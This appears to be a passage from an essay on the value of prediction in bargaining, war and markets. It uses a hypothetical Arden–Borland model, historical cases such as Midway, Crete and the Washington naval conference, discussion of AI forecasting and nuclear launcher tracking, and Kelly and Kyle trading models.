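The roughest forecast leaves Borland no worse off on average, because Arden's whole gain comes from avoiding wars. Once Arden knows which quarter Borland's limit falls in, it does best to demand only what the most warlike Borland in that quarter would accept, so there is no war. Any further improvement in the forecast only transfers wealth from Borland to Arden.

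Arden's ability to predict Borland's cost of war hurts Borland only when that cost is high. If the cost is 0.3, an Arden that can't predict it demands 0.75 and leaves Borland with 0.25, but an Arden that can predict it leaves Borland with 0.1. If the cost is below 0.15, Borland loses nothing, because it would have fought without the prediction and now gets a settlement worth as much to it as fighting.

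Some writers hope that AI will make such forecasts possible. Sarah Kreps, in an essay in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that advanced AI could make crises safer by helping leaders predict how rivals will read their actions. The example supports her on the risk of war, but if only Arden has the system, Borland may have to concede more to keep the peace. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suggest in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that AI might eventually reconstruct much of what ministers said in private without spying or leaks. They treat this as an open question, and a good record in forecasting tournaments wouldn't settle it.

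### What prediction can't change

Military strength and the costs of war set the range, and better prediction moves the deal within it. In the example, exact prediction helps Arden as much as weapons that would raise its chance of victory from 60% to about 74%. That large gain doesn't make up for a weak army. If Arden had only a 40% chance of winning, it would average 0.6 with exact prediction, less than the 0.656 it gets with a 60% chance and no forecast. If the costs of war were a tenth as large for both sides, the gain from exact prediction would also be a tenth as large.

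Arden also benefits from making the final demand. If Borland made it instead and knew Arden's cost, Arden would gain nothing from knowing Borland's limit, because Borland would offer Arden 0.5 and Arden could only accept this or fight for the same result.

Nuclear weapons limit what the forecaster can demand. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon argues that even a state with far superior AI could not safely invade a country able to destroy some of its cities, and that such a country could resist coercion over its vital interests. Arden might predict exactly which demands would threaten those interests, but it would still have to avoid making them.

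### The Washington Naval Conference

American negotiators had a forecast of how far Japan would give way at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where the leading naval powers agreed to limit their fleets. The United States and Britain wanted a ratio of 5-5-3 for battleships and aircraft carriers, which would hold Japan to 60% of either country's strength. Japan wanted 5-5-3.5, or 70%. Naval officers on both sides thought the difference might decide whether Japan could hold off the American fleet in a war.

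The codebreaker Herbert Yardley led a small American bureau, the "Black Chamber", that read Japan's secret telegrams. According to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*, it deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months. As the historian John Ferris explains in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* (2015), the telegrams included the lowest ratio that Tokyo would accept. The Americans therefore knew that Japan would give way if they held firm, and Japan accepted a ratio of 5-5-3.

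An NSA account credits Yardley's bureau with this result. Ferris agrees that the bureau helped, but thinks the ratio might have been the same without it. Britain and the United States were both demanding 5-5-3 from strong positions, and the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit without reading any telegrams. Japan, the weakest of the three naval powers, would also have fallen much further behind if all three had kept building ships. The codebreakers probably made the American negotiators more confident and spared them a concession they might otherwise have offered.

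The gain was also smaller than it looked. The United States scrapped more ships, built or under construction, than any other country, and in the following years it was unwilling to pay for new ones. Ferris estimates that the real ratio moved almost to 5-4-3, with Britain ahead of the United States. At 4 to 3, Japan would have had 75% of American strength, more than the 70% it had asked for, so the lack of new ships more than cancelled what the Americans had gained by reading telegrams.

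The 1927 Geneva naval conference failed even though British codebreakers could read the main American and Japanese codes. Britain wanted more cruisers than Congress would pay to match, and the Americans wanted Britain to cut its navy to a size the United States could afford to match. Knowing the other delegations' instructions did not help Britain reconcile these positions.

According to *SRH 149*, a history of American codebreaking, the budget of Yardley's bureau shrank to $25,000 and its staff to six before it closed in 1929. Two years later, Yardley published *The American Black Chamber*, which revealed what the bureau had done at the Washington conference. By then the Japanese public had also learned how hard Britain and the United States had pressed Tokyo at the 1930 London naval conference. Ferris argues that these revelations discredited the two naval treaties and the Japanese liberals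 who had agreed to them. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

Japan's naval leaders had demanded 70% at London before Yardley's book appeared, and would probably have tried to escape the limits without it, so the book can't have been the main reason. But it gave them a grievance that was easy to explain to the public. A government that wins a concession by reading its rival's instructions has to expect trouble if the rival finds out and can still leave the agreement.

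### How the predicted side can respond

An accurate forecaster will see through a simple bluff, but it can still be fooled if it relies on signs that its opponent can fake. In 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with British proposals for a peace conference. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary didn't see the need for a stronger warning to Germany until late in the crisis.

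Commitment is a better response, and it works best against a good forecaster. Suppose Borland can bind itself to reject any demand above 0.51. Arden foresees this and settles for 0.51, since war would give it only 0.5. Borland gets 0.49, compared with the 0.278 it averaged when Arden couldn't predict it at all. Borland exploits Arden's foresight much as the driver in Chicken does when he drives on, knowing that the other will foresee it. But the commitment has to be hard to undo, because Arden would also foresee a change of mind. And if Arden has already bound itself to demand more than 0.51, the two will fight.

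Borland could also delegate the decision to a general who doesn't care about the costs of war. The general would accept a demand of up to 0.6. If Arden understood this, it would demand 0.6 and leave Borland with 0.4, but if it knew nothing about the general, it would demand 0.75 and he would fight. Delegation is therefore safer for Borland when Arden predicts well.

Something similar happened at the London conference of 1930. Japan's civilian delegates wanted a compromise on cruisers and other lighter warships, but its naval leaders were ready to wreck the conference over their demand for 70%. The two factions hid their telegrams from each other, while British codebreakers read both sets. Ferris writes that for several weeks the British understood the split better than either faction did.

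The decrypts helped the British negotiator Robert Craigie find terms the civilians could accept. But they also confirmed that the navy's opposition was real, and Ferris concludes that this made Britain more willing to compromise. In practice, Japan got almost 70% of American strength in lighter warships for the life of the treaty. Britain's restraint also helped. The decrypts showed how much Japan's government feared the cost of another round of battleship building, and Ferris thinks a more ruthless negotiator could have used that to demand much more.

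Finally, Borland can refuse to deal. If its cost of war is 0.2 and Arden demands 0.8, Borland gets 0.2 on average whether it accepts or fights, but fighting leaves Arden with an average of 0.5 instead of 0.8. Anger, national pride or the hope of deterring later demands might then be enough to make Borland fight. Fearon suggests that small states sometimes fight hopeless wars to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue, as Finland may have done against the Soviet Union. A prudent Arden would therefore offer Borland more than its reservation point, giving up part of the forecast's value.

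### Forecasts that can't be proved

Instead of predicting Borland's limit, Arden might have a better forecast of who would win a war. Suppose Arden's forecasters rightly put its chance of victory at 60%, but Borland's forecasters put Arden's chance at 30%. If war would cost each side 0.1, Borland will concede at most 0.4, while Arden expects 0.5 from fighting. If Borland believed the 60% forecast, both would prefer any deal between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. Unless Arden can persuade Borland, it has to fight or accept less than it expects from fighting.

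Japan had this problem with Russia before their war of 1904–05. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and most European observers agreed. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds of victory at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia believed Japan wouldn't dare to fight and made no real concessions.

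The Russians would have had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement about the quality of Japan's army. Revealing the plan of attack might have been more convincing, but would have made the attack less likely to work. Japan's accurate forecast therefore helped it to plan the war, which it won, but not to get a settlement without fighting. The American and British governments also struggled to convince others when they warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

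In theory, Arden's firmness should make Borland less confident of winning, because a state that refuses to back down may know something its opponent doesn't. But in 1995 Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had become less confident of winning because an opponent stood firm. They did often change their minds about how willing the opponent was to fight.

A lead in judgement may be even harder to prove than a lead in data. Arden could show Borland a secret document, but if its forecasters make better sense of facts that both sides have, Borland would have to trust their reasoning. A long public record of accurate forecasts might help, though Borland could still suspect Arden of publishing only the forecasts that suited it.

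### When both sides can predict everything

Perfect prediction on both sides would prevent the wars that come from private information, but Fearon shows that war can also happen without it. Sometimes both sides know of a deal they would prefer to war, but also know that one of them would later break it.

Suppose Arden is growing stronger. The prize now yields 1 a year forever, and both sides value 1 received next year at 0.9 today, so the whole stream is worth 10. Each side loses 1 if they go to war. Arden would have a 0.4 probability of winning a war this year, but a 0.8 probability from next year on.

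If Borland attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, war will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, or 0.1 a year, and Arden will offer no more than that. Even if Arden hands over the whole prize this year, Borland's total from waiting is only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. So Borland attacks, and Arden can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. Both would have preferred a deal that gave Borland 0.6 of the prize every year, which would be worth 6 to Borland and 4 to Arden. But Arden would predictably demand more next year, and no court can hold it to a promise not to.

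In general, Borland attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are Arden's chances of winning now and later, and δ is today's value of a payment of 1 due next year. In the example, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.01. If Arden's chance rose only from 40% to 42%, the left side would be negative and Borland would have no reason to attack.

Fearon thinks fear of Russia's future strength made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914. German leaders expected Russia's army to keep growing, and Russia could not have credibly promised to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. Pruet and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI, arguing that a state that is falling behind has little reason to attack if the leading state's benefits come gradually, but more reason if they will suddenly become decisive.

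A forecasting advantage that compounded could frighten Borland in the same way. If Borland expected Arden's forecasters to make Arden much stronger within a few years, it might attack while it still could. It would still have that motive even if Arden could foresee the attack. Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes avoid such a war by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. Arden could let Borland use its forecasters, but it would then give up the lead that Borland feared.

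## Foreknowledge in war

Suppose Borland does attack, with four battalions that it can send through either of two mountain passes, and the larger force wins wherever they meet. Arden has six battalions. If it doesn't know which pass Borland will use and puts three at each, it loses. Its best option is to send all six to one pass, which works half the time. If its forecasters know which pass Borland will use, Arden can send all six there and win every time.

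The same forecast is worthless if Arden has only three battalions, which would lose anywhere, or ten, which is enough to put five at each pass. More generally, if the attacker has A units, the defender has D, and there are n places to attack, foreknowledge changes the result only when

A < D < nA

Outside that range, the defender is either too weak to win anywhere or strong enough to win everywhere. Within it, Arden's commanders still have to believe the forecast and move their troops in time, and the troops can still fight badly or have bad luck.

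### Midway

In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers could read enough of the Japanese navy's main code to know that a large operation was coming against a place the Japanese called "AF". Parker's *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway* traces the first correct guess to 13 March, when codebreakers at Corregidor in the Philippines linked AF to Midway, an American atoll north-west of Hawaii. Their colleagues in Hawaii and Melbourne later agreed. But in mid-May some naval staff in Washington still thought AF might be Samoa, the American west coast or Hawaii.

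Jasper Holmes, an officer at the Hawaii station, thought of a way to test whether AF meant Midway. Headquarters told Midway, over an undersea cable that the Japanese could not intercept, to announce by radio that its fresh-water plant had broken down. On 22 May the Melbourne station reported a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. The historian Craig Symonds told Pruitt of History.com that the codebreakers in Hawaii already knew the target and wanted to convince Washington. Like Japan before its war with Russia, they had to persuade others of what they knew, though in their case the others were on their own side.

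Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific fleet, asked his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, where the Japanese aircraft carriers would be when the Americans first saw them. Layton predicted a point 175 nautical miles north-west of Midway at six in the morning on 4 June. Nimitz later said that Layton was "five degrees, five miles, and five minutes off". *Battle of Midway* (Cox, 2017) suggests that the error was slightly larger. Layton's prediction was more accurate than the Japanese schedule because he had allowed for the weather, which the Japanese planners had not.

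Nimitz sent three carriers to wait in ambush. Japan had committed almost its whole navy to the operation but had spread the ships out to avoid frightening the Americans away, and its main force of battleships was several hundred miles behind. In the battle, four Japanese carriers with 248 aircraft faced three American carriers with 233, plus another 127 aircraft on Midway. Foreknowledge let the weaker navy fight at a place and time where the two sides were nearly equal.

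The Americans still came close to losing. Their torpedo bombers attacked first and scored no hits. The dive-bombers from one carrier, *Hornet*, never found the enemy. The 33 from *Enterprise* had also failed to find the Japanese fleet and were running low on fuel when their leader, Wade McClusky, saw a lone destroyer heading north-east at high speed. He guessed that it was rejoining the carriers and followed it. His aircraft arrived at the same time as 17 from *Yorktown*, which had taken off much later, and within five minutes they had wrecked three Japanese carriers. They crippled the fourth that afternoon.

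In *The Victory—Barely*, also from 2017, Cox calls the simultaneous arrival "a total fluke". He thinks *Yorktown*'s bombers alone could have sunk at most one carrier. Only one bomb hit the carrier *Akagi*, and if it had missed, *Akagi*'s aircraft might have disabled all three American carriers. In *Midway*, Wildenberg (2005) credits the victory to better American doctrine once the fleets met, but doctrine doesn't easily explain why McClusky happened to see that destroyer. Layton's forecast gave the Americans a good chance of winning a battle they might not otherwise have been able to fight.

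### Crete

British and Commonwealth forces had even fuller warning of the German attack on Crete a year earlier, but lost the island. NZHistory's *Overview* suggests that perhaps no other defenders have known so much about an enemy's intentions. Two weeks before the attack of 20 May 1941, Ultra decrypts described a plan for parachutists to seize the airfields at Maleme, Retimo and Heraklion, after which aircraft and ships would bring in more troops. The Allied commander, the New Zealand general Bernard Freyberg, had about 42,500 men against a German force of about 22,000.

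The defenders held out at Retimo and Heraklion. At Maleme, the colonel whose battalion held the hill above the airfield wrongly believed that the Germans had overrun two of his companies, and he pulled back during the first night. The Germans occupied the empty hill in the morning, and soon 20 of their transport planes were landing every hour. By 1 June the Allies had evacuated most of their troops.

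Historians have argued ever since about who was to blame. Antony Beevor and Callum MacDonald accuse Freyberg of misreading an Ultra signal on 21 May, so that he expected an invasion by sea and fatally delayed the counter-attack on the airfield. NZHistory's *The Controversies* finds this too simple, because the counter-attack involved only two battalions, fresh German troops had landed the day before, and an earlier start might not have saved it. Freyberg also had some reason to fear a landing by sea, since a signal of 13 May, reprinted in *The Battle of Crete 1941*, forecast that 10,000 Germans would arrive by ship. But the Germans had only two flotillas of small motor-sailing boats, and the Royal Navy stopped them.

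Freyberg's son gave a different explanation in a 1991 letter in The Spectator, *The truth about Crete*. He wrote that his father fully understood the signals and wanted to move troops from the beaches to the airfields. By his account, General Wavell, Freyberg's superior in Cairo, forbade him to act on Ultra alone because the authorities in London would rather lose Crete than the secret. If this is true, Britain sacrificed far more to protect Ultra at Crete than the written rules for later campaigns would suggest.

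The evidence that Freyberg was forbidden to move troops is thin. His son had a letter showing that Wavell had told Freyberg about Ultra and had forbidden him to mention the source to anyone else on the island. But the ban on moving troops seems to rest mainly on what Freyberg told his son shortly before dying in 1963. Stubbs, in *Indefensible?*, points out that Freyberg issued an order on 3 May that drew heavily on Ultra, and that in it he told the commander at Maleme to strengthen the airfield's defences. The commander changed little in the next 17 days. Freyberg also told Churchill in early May that he was "not in the least anxious about airborne attack". Both messages predate the fullest decrypt, so they don't disprove the son's account, but a general forbidden to use what he knew seems unlikely to have sent them.

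The dispute over Freyberg can distract from how the battle was fought. According to Stubbs, only 620 of the 7,702 New Zealanders in the Maleme sector were on the airfield, along with 369 airmen, marines and others. Nobody held the land just west of the airfield, where many Germans landed without losses. *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete* (Richter, 2013) adds that some battalions had only one radio and that the air force, hoping to use the runway again, refused to let the army blow it up. German aircraft controlled the sky by day. German junior officers and soldiers carried on without orders when their commanders died, while the defenders tended to wait for instructions.

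Freyberg may also have learned less from Ultra than people later assumed. *The Battle of Crete 1941* notes that the signals did not give the day of the attack. Richter thinks simple military logic pointed to the airfields anyway. If so, Freyberg could have guessed the most useful part of the forecast himself. Still, Hinsley (1992) judges in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* that the warning made Crete a Pyrrhic victory for Germany.

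### Warnings that leaders don't believe

Unlike the commanders on Crete, Israel's military intelligence chief, Eli Zeira, did not accept that an attack was coming in October 1973. Egypt had massed its army along the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise, but he remained sure that it would not cross. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) uses this as an example of ample evidence failing to change a closed mind. Israeli analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and they interpreted the troop movements accordingly. Israel had also taken costly precautions that spring, when Zeira had thought war unlikely, and no attack had come. A well-placed Egyptian source warned Israel hours before the October attack that war would start that day, but Israel's defence plans assumed at least 48 hours' notice.

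Before Midway, the Japanese navy ignored a warning from its own war games. The officer playing the Americans did what Nimitz later did, with much the same result, but the umpire ruled the moves impossible and put the lost ships back into play.

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argues that failures like these are inevitable. He thinks leaders' psychology causes more of them than analysts' failure to notice evidence. He also thinks reorganising the intelligence agencies cannot solve the problem, because the evidence is ambiguous and leaders often dismiss correct estimates.

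Some disbelief is reasonable, though. Suppose the chance of an attack is 2% in any year, and that a warning system detects 90% of attacks but also raises a false alarm in 5% of peaceful years. After a warning, the chance of an attack is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

A leader who thinks the warning is probably wrong is therefore right. But mobilising is still worthwhile if it costs less than 27% of the loss it would prevent, by the same rule Arden used to decide when to store grain. A government that does nothing just because an attack is unlikely is making a mistake, since an unlikely attack can still be likely enough to prepare for.

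Better forecasters could help here mainly by reducing false alarms. If they cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% of peaceful years and still caught 90% of attacks, a warning would mean a 65% chance of attack. Leaders would find such a warning easier to act on, and they would remember fewer expensive precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

### The warnings about Ukraine

From November 2021 the American and British governments warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, first in private and then in public. They released intelligence on Russia's troop build-up and on pretexts it might stage, and Britain described a plan to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv. Russia said its troops were on exercises. Several allies, including France and Germany, doubted it would launch a full invasion. On 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided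 to attack, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

The forecast did not deter Putin. He already knew his own plans, so he learned from it only that others knew them too, and he seems to have thought the plans were worth carrying out despite the likely response.

The warnings probably did more to prepare other governments. Britain flew anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in January, and Western states agreed on heavy sanctions within days of the attack. Russia also found it harder to use a staged incident as a pretext for war when Washington had already described the trick. It is hard to say how much of this depended on the warnings, because an unprovoked invasion would have united many of these governments anyway.

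One private warning concerned an airfield, as at Crete. In January, CIA director William Burns told President Zelensky that Russia would try to seize Hostomel airport near Kyiv. Russian helicopters landed troops there on the first day, but Ukrainian counter-attacks and shelling kept transport planes from bringing in reinforcements. Ukraine had left only a small garrison at the airport, so the speed of its response may have mattered more than the warning.

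The same governments that had predicted the invasion misjudged how the war would go. Many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. According to *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), Ukraine's resilience surprised most outside observers because they had overlooked how much it had prepared since Russia's first attack in 2014. Satellites and intercepted messages can show where an army is and what its orders are, but they reveal much less about how hard the other side will fight. The mistake mattered because a government that expects a country to collapse within a week has little reason to send it heavy weapons.

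### Force or foreknowledge?

The military historian John Keegan concluded from cases such as Midway and Crete that force decides wars and intelligence is secondary. In his words, "willpower always counts for more than foreknowledge". Elder (2006) replies in *Intelligence in War* that foreknowledge was the most decisive factor at Midway. He argues that battles always involve luck, but that without the codebreakers the Americans would never have had the chance to get lucky. A Hoover Institution reviewer thinks Keegan's own cases could support the opposite conclusion.

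Keegan and historians of intelligence disagree less than it seems. In *Intelligence in War*, a review of Keegan's book, Warner doubts that any historian of intelligence thinks intelligence matters more than force. Warner also objects that Keegan writes about generals and admirals and leaves out what intelligence does for national leaders, who have to decide whether to fight and whom to support.

How much foreknowledge matters depends partly on the balance of forces, as with Arden's battalions. At Midway the two sides were close enough in strength for foreknowledge to be decisive. Before the battle of El Alamein in October 1942, the British were receiving a continuous stream of Ultra intelligence, but Hinsley thinks it influenced the result less than their advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft.

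The war against German submarines in the Atlantic gives the best measure of the value of foreknowledge, because both sides' losses were recorded in ships and tons. In the four months to the end of June 1941, submarines sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month. That June, Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, began to read the German navy's messages, and the British navy used them to steer convoys around the submarines. From July to December, losses averaged 120,000 tons a month, almost a million tons less over the six months than at the earlier rate. Allowing for the growing number of submarines at sea, Hinsley estimates the saving at about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships.

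In March 1943 the codebreakers could still read many of the messages, but there were so many submarines that convoys had no safe route left. The Allies won that spring by attacking the submarines with more escorts, better radar and aircraft that could cover the middle of the ocean. Ultra made these forces far more effective, but it could no longer protect the convoys by itself.

Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley Park, used such cases to estimate how long the war would have lasted without Ultra. He thought the German general Erwin Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942 and submarines would have delayed the build-up in Britain. The Allies might then have had to postpone the invasion of Normandy from 1944 to 1946. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* reports that he called Ultra a "war-shortener", not a "war winner", and thought it shortened the war by at least one year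 and perhaps two.

Hinsley's estimate that Ultra saved Egypt is fairly secure, because the British commander at the time said the same. The two-year figure is much less certain. It depends on the Allies not finding other ways to make up for lost ships, and it is really an estimate of when they could have invaded France. The Soviet army might have defeated Germany before then, and the United States had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945. Hinsley raises both possibilities and says that nobody can settle them.

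He is more confident that the Allies would have won eventually. Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from Ultra, and as far as he knew, the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives with none. The United States joined the war that December. The historian Carr similarly thinks Midway brought forward a victory that American industry would have ensured anyway. Elder's figures support this view. After the battle the United States had five carriers left and thirteen under construction, while Japan had lost four of its six. If the Americans had lost their three carriers instead, they could have replaced them.

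So even a very large forecasting advantage mostly helped the stronger alliance win sooner, and it did not help when commanders neglected it. Hinsley believes the Allies might have avoided the defeat at Arnhem and the surprise German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944 if they had considered Ultra more carefully.

### Will AI end surprise?

Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues that AI will not eliminate surprise in war. Opponents hide the facts that matter most and plant false ones, which AI makes easier. Systems trained on past events will tend to miss unprecedented ones. In 1962 American spy planes stayed away from Cuba for 38 days, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything like that before. Leaders can also ignore a machine's warning as easily as an analyst's.

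The intelligence scholar Michael Handel described a paradox in which the riskier an attack looks, the less the defender expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game of an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. An AI system could learn about the paradox but couldn't remove it, since an attacker who knew which attacks the system rated unlikely could choose one of them.

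Brenner makes a good case that surprise will continue, but a state can gain an advantage just by being surprised less often than its rivals. His claim that probabilities can't usefully describe political futures goes too far, since superforecasters and AI systems do much better than chance on political questions in scored tournaments. The Cuban error was to rule out an unprecedented move. Even a 10% chance of missiles in Cuba would have been an excellent reason to send the planes back. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), Brenner himself accepts that AI will improve short-term political forecasting.

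*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) is more hopeful. It found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical crises, but identified two promising uses. AI could follow many more signs of approaching conflict than analysts have time to read, and it could quickly work out what might happen after a sudden shock, especially in countries that intelligence agencies usually neglect. The main obstacles are that wars are rare, which leaves little data to learn from, and that they can depend on one person's impulse. The Arab Spring, for example, began after a Tunisian fruit seller set himself on fire.

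AI forecasters have improved greatly since that report appeared in April 2025, but their tournament scores are weak evidence of how well they would predict rare surprise attacks. Balakrishnan and colleagues also mention reports that a system from the company Rhombus Power predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Such a success is hard to judge without knowing how often the system predicted invasions that never happened.

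### Finding hidden nuclear forces

Japan and Germany lost the Second World War over several years, which gave them time to adapt, even if they did not use it well. A successful nuclear first strike would give its victim no such time. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side having a *second-strike capability*, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. States protect some of these weapons by hiding them on submarines and mobile launchers. An attacker that could predict where each one would be when its missiles arrived might disarm its rival within hours. The attacker could then dictate terms, and the rival would have no obvious way to recover.

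This is the best argument that prediction alone could bring dominance, but it requires extremely accurate predictions. Suppose a state has 100 hidden launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is then that probability raised to the 100th power.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
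|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker that located launchers correctly 99 times in 100 would be an exceptionally good forecaster, but it would probably still face retaliation. Its errors also may not be independent, because one misunderstanding about how its rival hides launchers might cause it to miss many at once. It could not rehearse the whole attack to discover such a mistake, and it could check its past estimates only if it later learned where the launchers had been.

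The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that an AI lead could make a first strike realistic by the mid-2030s. According to the paper, AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth, and the leading state could then build what it needed for the attack faster than its rival could build defences. Most of the advantage in this scenario comes from cheap production. Prediction would not be enough even against missiles in fixed silos, whose positions are known, because the attacker must also destroy them before they can launch.

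A smaller improvement in tracking could be dangerous without being decisive. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains that AI could combine reports from drones and other sensors quickly enough to follow mobile launchers almost in real time, and could also help track submarines. A state that lost confidence in its hidden forces might feel it had to strike first in a crisis. The state with better tracking would then be less safe than before, much as Arden was worse off in Chicken once Borland knew about its foresight.

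Horowitz also gives reasons for doubt. Militaries are only beginning to bring AI into their nuclear systems, so there is little evidence about its effects. Militaries also test new equipment strictly, and leaders usually want to control escalation themselves rather than leave it to a machine. He expects states that trust their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI than states that do not.

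The threatened state can also respond by building more launchers, moving them less predictably, adding decoys or interfering with the sensors. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. If the state doubled its launchers from 100 to 200, the attacker's chance of destroying them all would fall from 37% to 13%. But if AI made the attacker's weapons much cheaper, a poorer rival might struggle to keep up.

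A state could also prepare to fire as soon as its sensors detected an attack, so its launchers would not need to survive the strike. Better tracking would then help the attacker very little, but a false alarm could start a war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the system was wrong and reported a malfunction.

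## Turning predictions into money in markets

Arden needed six battalions to benefit from knowing which pass Borland would attack, but a forecaster in a market needs only some money and somebody willing to take the other side of a bet. Winnings can pay for larger bets, so a small forecasting advantage could compound most easily in a market.

### How fast an edge could grow

Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds on a long series of events, and each bet has a 54% chance of winning. If she stakes everything every time, she will soon lose it all. If she always stakes the same small sum, she gains steadily but her winnings don't compound. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how to make her money grow as fast as possible in the long run. If she wins with probability p and stakes a share f of her money each time, its average growth per bet is

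g = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

At even odds, g is highest when f = 2p − 1.

| Chance of winning | Best share to stake | Growth per bet | Bets needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 8% | 0.32% | 216 |
| 62% | 24% | 2.9% | 24 |
| 80% | 60% | 19% | 4 |

These edges are stipulated, and nobody has shown that a forecaster could find even odds on such bets for long. (Alexander's anchors also gave 54% and 62%, but those were average forecasts, and these are chances of winning a bet.)

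Kelly's main result was that the highest possible growth rate of a gambler's money equals the amount of information she receives, measured as engineers measure it for telephone lines. A tip that is always right about an even bet carries one bit and lets her double her money. A tip that is right 62% of the time carries about 0.042 bits, so she needs about 24 of them to double it.

The online introduction *The Kelly Criterion* describes someone who starts with $100 and bets 300 times on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Betting $1 on heads each time brings an average profit of $60. If she instead bets 20% of her current money each time, the share given by the Kelly criterion, she will typically end with about $42,000. But if she bets half her money each time, she will typically end with less than a cent, even though every bet is in her favour.

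Calibration therefore matters as much as having an edge. If the gambler thinks her chance of winning is 62% when it is really 54%, she will stake 24% of her money instead of 8%. Over many bets, her money will shrink by about 1% per bet, even though she wins more often than she loses.

Even with the 54% edge, a well-calibrated gambler who started with $1,000 and made a hundred such bets a day, one after another, would typically have more than $100 trillion within three months, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. This absurd result comes from assuming that the odds stay the same however much she bets.

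### How trading moves the price

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market in which an informed trader's own orders affect the price. Suppose a share in a shipping company has an expected value of 100 crowns, with a standard deviation of 10, and only Arden knows its exact value. Other people buy and sell at random, perhaps because they need cash or have some to invest, and their net orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Dealers see only everyone's combined net orders, and set the price at their best estimate of the share's value.

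If Arden knows that the shares are worth 110, it does best to buy 1,000 of them. The dealers can't tell Arden's orders from the random ones, so they raise the price only part of the way, to 105 on average. Arden makes 5 crowns a share, or 5,000 in total. If it bought 2,000 shares, the average price would be 110 and it would make nothing. Averaged over all the values that the shares might have, Arden's profit is

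expected profit = ½ × σᵥ × σᵤ = ½ × 10 × 1,000 = 5,000

Here σᵥ is the standard deviation of the shares' value and σᵤ is the standard deviation of uninformed trading. Arden's own wealth isn't in the formula, so having ten times as much money wouldn't help. If uninformed trading doubled, Arden could trade twice as much without moving the price further, and would earn twice as much.

Anyone who sees the price also learns half of what Arden knows, in the sense that their variance for the shares' value falls from 100 to 50. If Arden can spread its orders over a day of continuous trading, it earns twice as much, but by the end of the day the price reveals everything Arden knows. Arden had the same problem when it fished for herring, but here other people's random trades partly hide its own.

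Competition reduces each trader's profit. In Kyle's one-day model, if Borland had the same information and both traded at once, each would expect to earn about 2,360 crowns instead of 5,000. If ten traders had it, each would expect about 290. So if a company sold a forecasting system to everyone, each buyer would earn very little by trading on its forecasts.

### Who would bet against a better forecaster?

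Suppose Arden offers Borland an even bet that the strait will close this winter. Borland's own forecast is 50%, so the bet looks fair. But Borland knows that Arden would offer it only if Arden's forecasters had said 80%, so it refuses. Arden could offer better odds, but Borland would refuse any bet that Arden still expected to profit from, for the same reason.

Milgrom and Stokey's *Information, trade and common knowledge* (1982) proved a general version of this, which economists call the *no-trade theorem*. Suppose rational, cautious traders have already made all the exchanges that benefit them, and then some of them receive private information. If they would all interpret any evidence the same way, they can never agree on another trade, because each would infer from the others' willingness to trade that they themselves would lose by it.

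A forecaster that everyone knows to be better can therefore profit only from people who have some other reason to trade, such as insurance or fun, or who overrate their own judgement. For example, Borland's bakers might knowingly pay Arden more than a fair price for a contract that pays out if the strait closes. The money would arrive just when flour became expensive, so both sides would gain from the trade.

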